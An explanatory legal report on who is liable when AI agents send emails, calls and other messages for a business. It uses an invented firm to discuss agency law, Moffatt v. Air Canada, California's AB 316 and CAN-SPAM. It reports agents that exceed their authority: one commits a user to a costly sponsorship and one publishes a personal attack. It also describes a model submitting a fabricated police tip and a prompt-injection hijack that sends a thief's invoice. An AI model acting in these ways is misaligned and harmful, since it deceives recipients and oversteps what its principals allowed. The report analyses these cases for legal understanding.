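# Legal liability for messages sent by AI agents on a business's behalf

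## What a message-sending AI agent is and which laws apply to it

A business that emails a prospect, phones a customer or replies to a complaint is legally responsible for having permission to send the message, for the truth of its contents and for any promise in it. Until recently a person wrote each message, or at least the template behind it, but many businesses now leave this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and take actions towards a goal that someone has given it. A language model is a program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text. An agent can write a different email to each of several thousand people and send them all before anyone at the business has read one.

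AI agents cannot be sued. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, considers it settled that they are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that their actions count as those of their owners. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*, a proposal for how courts should divide liability. It is much less clear which business is liable and under which rule. The law firm FKKS describes "a great deal of uncertainty" because autonomous software does not fit neatly into any existing legal framework.

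In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. A sales representative is a common example. Software cannot agree to anything, so this report uses "AI agent" for the software and "legal agent" for the person.

### How an AI agent comes to send a message

Northgate is an invented firm that sells building materials wholesale. Its AI agent sends 20,000 marketing emails, 3,000 of them to people in California, and makes 2,000 marketing calls by voice. It also answers customers' questions and complaints, and it may grant discounts of up to 10%. Nobody at Northgate reads the messages before they go out. These numbers matter legally because California has its own statute on misleading commercial email, marketing calls face stricter rules than email, and the agent has no permission to bargain beyond 10%.

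Commercial products already work much like this. FKKS describes marketing software that continuously draws data from platforms such as Salesforce, decides when and how to trigger an email, and may use a language model to write the personalised text.

The sequence begins when a Northgate sales manager types a goal, perhaps to win back trade customers who have not ordered since the spring. The software combines that instruction with Northgate's standing rules, such as its discount limit, and with whatever data the agent can reach, including customer records, price lists, earlier correspondence and new emails. The software sends all of this to the language model as text. The model breaks the goal into steps and, for the next step, produces a short structured request that specifies a tool, a recipient, a subject line and a body.

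A language model cannot send anything itself, so ordinary software reads its request and passes it to the tool, which logs in to Northgate's email service with a password or access token that Northgate has supplied. The email leaves from Northgate's real address, and the recipient may be unable to tell it from one that an employee typed. The result, whether a delivery notice or a customer's reply, goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

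### Settings and parties

How much of this a person sees depends on the deployer, the business that uses an AI agent and gives it accounts, data and permissions. Some deployers only let the agent draft messages. An employee asks for an email, reads the text and decides whether to send it, and Yao observes that the causal chain is then short and transparent. Other deployers let the agent send a message once an employee has approved it. Northgate lets its agent send messages without approval. According to FKKS, the difference between agents that need confirmation and agents that act autonomously matters "enormously" for authority and liability.

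Approval may be less effective in practice than it appears. If a Northgate employee spent 30 seconds on each of the 20,000 emails, reading them all would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. A firm in that position will probably approve a template and a sample, and send the rest unread. A single campaign can also mix the settings, as when a manager approves the opening email and the agent handles the replies alone. For this reason, Yao would have courts classify the particular step that caused the harm, not the incident as a whole. Yao adds that a single permission prompt at set-up matters little once an agent is acting over time.

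Northgate's vendors supply the agent, the underlying model and the messaging service, and may be one company or several. The recipient, who may be a consumer or another business, usually knows only the name on the message and has no contract with any vendor. Northgate and its vendors can agree who will bear a loss, but FKKS notes that such contracts cannot always override statutory obligations or remove the basic duties each of them owes to outsiders. A recipient with a complaint will normally go to Northgate first.

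### Four ways a message goes wrong

The cause of a bad message affects who could have prevented it and what a claimant will have to prove. The simplest cause is a factual error, as when Northgate's agent tells a builder that an insulation board has a fire rating it lacks. Language models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and people pass them on. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after the court questioned whether they existed. An agent can also send a message to the wrong person. Li imagines an insurance claims adjuster's agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

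An agent may also go beyond its instructions, as Northgate's would if it granted a 25% discount. Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

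Sometimes the agent does exactly what its user asks, but the instruction is bad. For example, a Northgate manager might tell it to write that a sale ends on Friday, knowing that it does not, or to email people who have asked the firm to stop. A more cautious model might refuse, but the fault begins with the manager.

In a hijack, an outsider plants text where the agent will read it, such as in an incoming email, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The agent might then use Northgate's real account to send customers an invoice with a thief's bank details.

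These causes overlap, especially when the instructions were loose. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the project and blog about the work, and had not reviewed the post. The agent could be described as exceeding its instructions, or as carrying out instructions that were too open-ended to be safe.

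Yao proposes that courts settle such cases from the agent's log, the record of its prompts, tool calls and approvals, by asking:

- whether a person had set a goal;
- whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act;
- whether the act fell within the agent's permissions;
- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as a legally consequential commitment, without confirmation.

Northgate's 25% discount served the manager's goal, but it exceeded the agent's permission and nobody had confirmed it. Yao would treat it as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and would treat the case differently if the agent had replaced its goal with another. Yao's method depends on a good log, which a court may not have. Li describes two incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in which it was hard to reconstruct what the software had done and why.

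### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident on 18 July 2026 does not fit neatly under any one of these causes. Late that day, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described a sighting of someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields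 empty.

The model submitted a form to the police containing a fabricated statement in the voice of a witness, which nobody had told it to invent. Anthropic's instructions, as ABC News reports them, barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not forbid the model to send in a form. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model appears to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its view may change with further analysis. That distinction could matter a great deal in a fraud case, although it did not change what the police received.

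The tip went to spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and, according to the police department, reported it on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic both developed and deployed the model in this incident, so nobody had to divide responsibility between the model's developer and a business using it, which is the question Northgate would face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, one of several kinds of behaviour that the company judges to have had minimal real-world impact. The tip was not a commercial message, so the incident does not test the rules on marketing. The instructions are the part most relevant to a deployer,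 because a list of forbidden acts does not rule out acts its author did not think of.

### The bodies of law

American courts and regulators mostly apply laws older than the technology to messages sent by AI agents. No single American statute governs all of these messages, and one email can raise several separate legal questions.

| Body of law | Question for a court or regulator | Example at Northgate |
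|---|---|---|
| Anti-spam | May the business send this commercial email, and does the email identify the sender honestly and offer a way to opt out? | The 20,000 marketing emails |
| Telemarketing | Did the recipient give the consent that this call or text requires? | The 2,000 voice calls |
| Consumer protection | Would the message mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters? | The sale that does not end on Friday |
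| Fraud | Did somebody make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, so that another person would rely on it? | The manager who ordered the false deadline |
| Agency | Did the business authorise the message, lead the recipient reasonably to believe that it had, or accept the message afterwards? | The 25% discount |
| Electronic transactions | Can a program that acts without review by an individual (an "electronic agent" in the statutes) form a contract? | A customer's acceptance of a price the agent quoted |
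| Data security | Did the business take reasonable care of the data and accounts within the agent's reach? | The invoice with a thief's bank details |

A message can comply with one of these laws and still break another. For example, Northgate may have the right to email a customer but mislead the customer in that email. Before most of these rules can apply, a court must also treat the message as the act of a particular person or business, which lawyers call attribution. Some claims fall outside these seven bodies of law. FKKS reports numerous suits under wiretapping statutes, chiefly the California Invasion of Privacy Act, over AI systems that allegedly intercept or join communications without consent. A claimant may also argue that the agent is a defective product.

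### Liability and damages

Under strict liability, a business is liable for a violation however careful it was. Under negligence, it is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused harm. Suppose a software fault leads Northgate's agent to call 50 people who had withdrawn their consent. Under strict liability, the claimants would need to prove that the agent called them and that it lacked their consent. The quality of Northgate's testing would not matter, though it would be the main issue in a negligence case.

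Negligence also requires that the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to establish for this kind of software. Yao argues that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and that a user cannot predict which route an agent will take. Some scholars reply that courts should consider the type of harm rather than the particular instance, since anyone who deploys a language model can expect it to state some falsehoods. That seems enough to impose a duty of care on Northgate. Yao accepts that the reply helps to establish a duty, but objects that it gives a court no way to divide fault among several parties.

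Statutory damages are a fixed sum that the defendant owes for each violation, even if no one proves a loss. Under the main federal statute on marketing calls, they start at $500 a call. If all 2,000 of Northgate's calls violated the statute, the damages would total at least $1 million.

Few people would hire a lawyer over one $500 call. In a class action, one or a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if the court finds that the claims have enough in common. Claims over automated messages often do, because one wrong setting affects the whole list. They may have less in common when an AI agent writes each message afresh, since the defendant can argue that the recipients received different statements.

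Some statutes contain a due-care defence, which removes or reduces liability for a business that had reasonable preventive procedures. Where a strict rule has no such defence, Northgate's safeguards reduce its liability only by preventing violations. For each violation that still occurs, Northgate owes the same fixed sum as a careless competitor.

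## Deciding whether the message is the business's own act

Suppose that Northgate's AI agent, while emailing lapsed trade customers, tells a builder that returning customers get 25% off this month. Northgate has no such offer, and the agent isn't allowed to give discounts above 10%. The builder orders insulation with a list price of $40,000, expecting to pay $30,000, and Northgate sends an invoice for $36,000. Whatever claim the builder brings for the other $6,000, a court must first find a reason to hold Northgate responsible for the email.

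A court could treat the AI agent as a tool, so that anything the software sends is Northgate's own statement. It could borrow the rules on legal agents and ask whether Northgate authorised the discount or appeared to. Or it could ask whether Northgate was careless in letting the software send such emails. The 10% cap is irrelevant to attribution if the agent is a tool, but it can be decisive under agency rules, and in a negligence case it is evidence that Northgate took some care.

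### Why software is not a legal agent

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and courts often follow. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition of agency as a "fiduciary relationship" in which both sides consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of his or her own.

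Software does not meet this definition because it cannot consent. It also cannot owe the duties of a legal agent, who must act loyally and with normal care, stay within the authority given, and tell the principal what the principal would want to know. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that the law enforces these duties through penalties, such as lost pay and punitive damages, which have no effect on a program.

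Software also has no assets. If a legal agent makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal, the outsider can hold the agent personally liable on it. If an AI agent wrote to the builder without naming Northgate, the builder could not recover any money from the AI agent.

A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but finds the support for it thin. The words "at present" leave room for change, and the comment cites a single article from 2000 while omitting earlier writers who had argued the opposite. Matthew Scherer, a later critic, observes that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act directly against instructions, which fairly describes Northgate's problem. On the other side, Anthony Bellia argues that nobody would recognise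 the relationship between a person and a bot as one of principal and agent. Kolt takes a possible compromise from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in which the case for agency rules grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

### The AI agent as a tool

If the AI agent is an instrument, the messages it sends are the business's own. In the same way, if a business sends 500 letters with the wrong price, they are its letters whichever program merged the text. Northgate let the software use Northgate's account and name, so the email to the builder is Northgate's email. The builder does not have to show that anyone approved the 25% figure.

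If the law treats an AI program as the business's tool, the business cannot avoid liability by arguing that the program exceeded its authority or that the business did not control it. Under agency law, a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, as Simon Chesterman notes in a passage that Kolt quotes. Agency rules could therefore fail when software behaves most unexpectedly. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, sees a perverse incentive in this, because if liability depends on control, the operator of an AI program could avoid liability by not controlling it.

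However, attributing the email to Northgate does not show that it was careless, or that the builder was right to take it seriously. If the agent had offered 95% off, the email would still be Northgate's own, and a court would need other rules, on mistake in contract or reasonable reliance in tort, to reach a sensible result. Kolt makes the more basic objection that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors", because people set them a goal and no longer direct each task. That seems right as a description of the technology, but it does not follow that the business should be liable for less.

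### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a business's automated statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the business and then decided the case in negligence.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline and, by Moffatt's account, learned that the fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the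 employee mentioned claiming the reduced rate after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's reading of the argument, though people often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument is still strange, because businesses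 routinely answer for what their human representatives tell customers.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

The duty arose from the relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for the information there whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full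 price. Air Canada's defence based on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, failed because the airline never produced the relevant part.

The finding of negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not discuss how the airline had tested or monitored it. He inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check the chatbot's answers against another page. If courts reasoned this way, liability would be close to strict, because a false answer would nearly always be enough to establish negligence. Rivers might have had to analyze the issue more fully if Air Canada had submitted test records.

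The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price it took Moffatt to have paid and two bereavement fares with their taxes and charges. Moffatt in effect received the discount that the chatbot had described. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36, so the award appears to be C$10 too low.)

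The case carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal decided this small claim on written submissions, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. The decision does not bind courts in British Columbia or the United States. Business Law Today considers it a useful reminder for companies but notes that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The lawyer Barry Sookman is more positive, and his *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

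The decision also leaves open whether the chatbot used a language model. Desai and Riedl point out that many chatbots do not, and instead match keywords to templates. Northgate's agent composes its own offers and sends them to people who have not asked for them. The builder could still make the same argument as Moffatt, but might find reliance harder to prove, because a court may expect a trade buyer to check an unusual price. American states also differ on when a business owes a duty of care over purely financial loss.

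### Applying agency rules by analogy

A court could instead ask what the legal result would be if a sales representative had written the email. It would not have to decide that software is a legal agent.

**Actual authority** covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands that to include. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The employer probably authorised the expense by implication, since the matter was urgent and the instructions did not mention cost. Implied authority can be broad. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a 1999 federal case, authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with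 their housing and transport.

Northgate's express cap of 10% rules out actual authority for 25%. Without the cap, the result would be less certain. A manager who told the agent to do whatever it takes to win back trade customers may have authorised a generous discount, even if the manager later regrets it. The legal test depends on what the agent reasonably believed, but software probably doesn't believe anything in the relevant sense, so a court would probably have to ask what a competent sales representative would have understood from the same prompt.

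**Apparent authority** can bind Northgate despite the cap, because it protects outsiders who could not have known about the cap. The builder would have to show that Northgate's own conduct created a reasonable belief that the sender could offer 25%. The agent's assurance that it has authority is not enough. That conduct might include giving the agent a company address and a sales title, letting it quote prices, and honouring its earlier quotations. A 25% discount to win back a trade customer is plausible, but a 95% discount would put most builders on notice. If Northgate had told its customers in writing that discounts never exceed 10%, the claim would probably fail.

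**Ratification** would make the discount binding even if Northgate had never authorised it. The principal must usually know the important facts and then accept the transaction, expressly or by conduct. If a Northgate manager reads the email and ships the insulation at $30,000, the firm has ratified the price. Ratification is harder to establish when other software processes the order and nobody at the firm sees the discount.

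Honouring a mistaken quotation may still be good business. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools to run much of a fast-growing company, honoured the prices the software misquoted, and kept testing it to prevent further errors. But such a policy also affects a business's legal position, because each discount Northgate honours makes it more reasonable for the next customer to believe that the agent is authorised to offer one.

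**Vicarious liability** makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. It matters most when a message harms someone who is not party to any deal, for example if the agent had falsely told the builder that a competitor's insulation failed a fire test. A human salesperson who told that lie to win an order would probably be acting within the scope of employment, even against instructions, because the lie was part of selling and served the employer.

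The analogy between employees and software is weaker here. Vicarious liability requires that the employee has committed a wrong, but a program has no legal duty to break and, as far as the law is concerned, no state of mind. Courts would have to judge the message as if a person had sent it. One reason to do so, given by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, is that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

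### Negligence in deploying or supervising the agent

The builder could also base a claim on what people at Northgate did, which avoids the question of what the software is. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. Kolt suggests that a similar rule could apply to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

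The builder might argue that Northgate wrote the 10% cap into the agent's instructions but did nothing to stop a message that ignored it. For example, nobody may have sampled the outgoing emails, or a manager may have left the agent running after an earlier customer queried a strange discount. Northgate would point to its testing, its monitoring and the cap itself. Claimants in other AI cases have also focused on human conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *AB 316*, cites suits over discrimination, price-fixing and harm to children in which claimants blamed the people who designed the tools, used them to fix prices or carelessly exposed children to them.

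This is usually the hardest way for a claimant to win. The builder has to prove carelessness, and most of the evidence is on Northgate's systems. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which should not be difficult to show here, because a firm that writes a discount cap has plainly foreseen that the agent might offer too much. Foreseeability would be harder to show for a message like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which the model's instructions did not address.

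Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so by analogy an AI agent built for selling insulation should meet a higher standard of care than a general-purpose assistant doing the same job. This seems reasonable, but Kolt argues that it might discourage the largest developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less reliable products.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

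AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. When a plaintiff alleges that artificial intelligence caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which easily includes Northgate's agent.

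The same section still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, meaning one that can defeat a claim the plaintiff has proved. They may also present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was partly at fault.

Legislators added these exceptions after May 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined a bill that contained only the ban. The committee quoted an earlier analysis, according to which the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, complained that it would remove foreseeability from the case and risk strict liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), in *AB 316*, records amendments of 2 September that clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The enacted text expressly protects evidence of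 foreseeability.

If the builder is Californian and sues for negligent misrepresentation, Northgate cannot argue in its defense that the agent invented the discount on its own. It can argue that the builder would have ordered anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the error, that the vendor supplied a faulty update, or that the builder should have questioned the price. It cannot assign a share of the blame to the software, which is neither a person nor an entity. In practice, the permitted and barred arguments may be hard to tell apart, because "Nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" is evidence about foreseeability but sounds much like the argument that the statute bars.

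AB 316 also does not create liability. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*, 2025). The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the barred defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The Assembly committee found no sign that anyone had tried it in California and doubted that it would work. The statute's direct effect is therefore probably small, though it saves claimants from litigating the defence.

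A harder question is whether a defendant may argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The Assembly committee asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it acted ultra vires, or outside the scope of its duties. The statute does not mention authority. Northgate could argue that it never authorised the 25%, and that this objection does not depend on the agent's autonomy. A court would have to decide whether this was a separate argument or the barred defence reworded. The question does not arise if the court treats the agent as a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

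### Whether to adapt agency law

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to predict what will go wrong with AI agents, but he does not claim that software can be a legal agent. Anyone who delegates work faces a principal-agent problem: the agent knows things that the principal does not, the instructions are always incomplete, and the agent may serve other interests or hand the work to someone else. Kolt argues that AI agents create the same problems even if they have no self-interest.

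Northgate's goal of winning back lapsed customers, for example, is easy to measure but leaves out profit margin and the accuracy of its emails. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. An unauthorised 25% discount is a mild example, because it reduces profit margin to win back a customer.

Employers manage the same problems with employees through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt's strongest point is that these methods may not work on software that acts too fast for anyone to watch and for reasons nobody can interpret. He would therefore assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. By that test, Northgate should be liable for the email because it could have restricted the agent or read a sample of its messages. A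 vendor could also be liable if it knew more about the agent's faults than Northgate did. Kolt adds that regulators and developers need better records of what agents do, with identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved.

Desai and Riedl accept much of this list of problems but would solve them with engineering. They argue that if software does not fear penalties, it makes little sense to adapt rules that rely on that fear. An AI agent usually acts on other systems through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. An agent cannot buy blueberries for $4 a pint unless the shop's system accepts the sale. Software can also be required to report what it does, with far less room to disobey than a human agent has. Desai and Riedl would add a duty of loyalty to the aims developers train models for, and would have agents explain their plans before they act. They also criticise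 Kolt for concentrating on the principal and neglecting outsiders such as the builder, whom agency law exists partly to protect.

Their argument is persuasive for transactions that pass through a structured system, but less so for messages. Northgate's order software can reject any discount above 10%, while an email tool accepts whatever text the model writes. The agent can promise 25% in an email without requesting it through the order software, and the dispute begins as soon as the builder relies on that promise. Northgate would need a further check on the text. It could also have ordinary software add a line to every email stating that discounts above 10% require written confirmation from a manager. That would inform the builder of the limits of the agent's authority, which Desai and Riedl think technology can do better than agency law.

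Desai and Riedl also warn against describing software as though it were a person, because they fear this could lead to legal personhood for AI systems and a new liability shield for the businesses behind them.

Both articles concentrate on the agent and the person who uses it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents, which Lee calls shadow principals, also have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agents do. For instance, Northgate's vendor might update the model so that it agrees to customers' requests more readily and begins to offer larger discounts, even though nobody at Northgate has changed its instructions. Traditional agency law assumes that Northgate controls an agent acting for it, and Lee finds that the law lacks adequate tools for a third company with this kind of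 influence. Lee would adapt the existing doctrines rather than abandon them.

If the agent is a tool, the vendor's influence does not weaken the builder's claim, because Northgate chose the product and put its own name on the email. The vendor's influence matters more if a court applies agency rules, because those rules depend on control and Northgate may have controlled only part of what its agent did.

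## Checking whether the agent may send the email

Even if a marketing email counts as Northgate's own act, Northgate may have had no right to send it. In the United States, the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* lets businesses email strangers without asking first, as long as each email is honest about its source and subject and gives the recipient a way to stop further ones. Canada, Britain and the European Union start from the rule that a marketer needs consent, but they differ over whether that rule protects business recipients such as Northgate's builders.

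The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the Act's main enforcer. It explains in its guide for businesses that the Act covers single emails as well as bulk mail and makes no exception for email between businesses. The Act therefore covers all 20,000 of Northgate's marketing emails, as well as a sales email that the agent writes to one builder.

### Commercial and transactional messages

Most of the Act's duties apply only to commercial messages, meaning those whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. Order confirmations, delivery notices and product recalls are "transactional or relationship messages", which must have accurate routing information but are exempt from most other requirements.

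Many business emails mix commercial and transactional content. The FTC treats a mixed email as commercial if a reasonable recipient would take the subject line for an advertisement, or if the transactional part does not come mainly at the beginning. Its guide compares two emails with the subject line "Your Account Statement". One is probably transactional because it opens with a shipment and a payment date and ends with a line about new mini-widgets. The other is probably commercial because it opens with discounts and mentions the customer's order only in the last line.

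When an email combines advertising with other content, such as building news, the test also covers the body as a whole. The FTC's rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, lists as factors where the advertising is placed, how much of the message it takes up, and how colour, graphics and type size are used to highlight it.

Northgate's agent writes each message from scratch instead of filling in a template, so the order of the contents can vary. If it opens a delivery notice with an offer on plasterboard, the email probably counts as commercial rather than transactional. It then needs an opt-out notice and a postal address, which Northgate's delivery notices may not include.

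### Who initiates an email that software wrote

The duties fall mostly on anyone who "initiates" a commercial email. Congress defined this as originating or transmitting the email, or procuring someone else to do so. More than one person can initiate the same email, and the definition doesn't require a human to have chosen the recipient or written the words. Northgate set the goal and the emails left through its account, so it would struggle to deny that it initiated them, at least if no outsider had hijacked the agent. Northgate is also the "sender", the Act's term for an initiator whose own products the email promotes.

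To "procure" an email is to pay or induce "another person" to initiate it. Software is not a person, so Northgate does not procure the emails its own AI agent sends. It may do so, however, by hiring a marketing firm that runs an agent on its behalf. Both firms may then be liable, and the FTC warns that a business cannot contract away its responsibility to comply.

A vendor avoids liability if it provides only "routine conveyance", meaning that it automatically transmits or stores a message for which someone else has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. An email service that delivers to Northgate's customer list fits this description. A vendor whose product finds prospects and decides which of them to contact fits it less well. That vendor could argue that Northgate identified the recipients by describing the customers it wanted, but "roofing contractors in Ohio" describes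 a market rather than identifying particular people. The company that supplies the language model does not interact with the email system, although a claimant might argue that composing a message is part of originating it.

### Headers and subject lines

The header, which consists of the sending address, domain name, routing information and "from" line, must not be materially false or misleading. A "from" line that accurately identifies any person who initiated the email is acceptable. AI sales tools often sign messages with an invented name, and Northgate's agent might write as "Emma from Northgate". This is probably safe under the header rule if the address and domain are Northgate's, because the Act's test is mainly whether the recipient, an internet provider or an investigator could trace and answer the sender. The invented name could still mislead customers in other ways.

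Subject lines carry more risk. An agent told to get replies may begin one with "Re:" although the builder has never written to Northgate, or write "Maria suggested I get in touch" when there is no Maria. The federal test is whether the subject line would be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact regarding the email's contents or subject matter. Commentary on the website Terms.Law treats "RE: Your Account" as misleading when there was no earlier correspondence, though this is not a court ruling. Northgate could respond that a bare "Re:" misrepresents the earlier correspondence but not the email's contents. That argument is much weaker for "Re: your order" when there is no order, and an invented introduction is a false statement of fact made only to get the email opened.

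### Opt-outs and the postal address

Every commercial email must also include a notice that it is an advertisement (unless the recipient has already agreed to receive it), a valid postal address, and an explanation of how to opt out. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days after the email is sent, and the sender has 10 business days to act on a request. A language model that writes the entire message may sometimes leave out the footer containing this information, so these duties are easier to meet if ordinary code adds a fixed footer to every email.

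Recipients do not always opt out through the footer. Suppose a builder replies, "We've moved to another supplier, no need to keep writing." A human reader would take that as a request to stop, but an agent whose goal is to win customers back may treat it as an objection and offer a lower price.

Whether the next email breaks the Act depends on the opt-out method Northgate offered, because the Act protects requests made through that method. If the footer invites people to reply, the builder's sentence probably counts as an opt-out request, and the 10 days begin. If the footer offers only a link, Northgate can argue that the builder did not use it. That argument is a poor one to rely on, because a regulator or jury will see from the reply that the builder wanted no more email.

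The agent can also go wrong by asking questions when someone opts out. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2008), the FTC barred senders from requiring people who opt out to do more than send a reply email or visit a single web page, or to give any information beyond their email address and opt-out preferences. An agent that asks "Which company are you with?" before removing someone breaks that rule. An opt-out applies to the address that received the email, so a builder with two addresses may have to opt out twice. Northgate may not pass an opted-out address to anyone else for marketing, which matters if several agents share a prospect list.

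### Harvested and guessed addresses

An AI agent with a web browser can collect builders' addresses from trade directories in minutes. People often say that American law bans this, but Congress wrote a narrower rule. Harvesting is an aggravated violation only if three further conditions hold:

- the email is already unlawful for another reason, such as a misleading subject line;
- the website displayed a notice that its operator would not transfer addresses to others for emailing;
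- the person who initiated the email knew the address came from such a site, or the circumstances fairly imply that knowledge.

Sales software often guesses a person's email address by trying several combinations of initials and surname at the company's domain. If the email is otherwise unlawful, automatically generating "numerous permutations" is an aggravated violation under the Act even if no website displayed a notice, which makes guessing riskier in that respect than collecting addresses from websites. A court can triple the damages for an aggravated violation in suits by states and internet providers.

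California law goes further. Section 17529.4 of its Business and Professions Code, in the California Legislature's 2005 text, forbids collecting addresses posted on the internet in order to send unsolicited advertising to Californians, even without a notice. Because the section applies even without deception, federal law may override it.

### Which duties depend on knowledge

Northgate's managers read none of the emails, so it matters which duties they can break without knowing it.

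| Duty under CAN-SPAM | Does a breach depend on knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Accurate header | Generally no |
| Subject line that does not mislead | Yes, actual or implied |
| Advertisement label, postal address, working opt-out | No |
| Stopping within 10 business days of an opt-out | No for the sender; yes for a firm acting on its behalf |
| Rules on harvested and guessed addresses | Yes, actual or implied |

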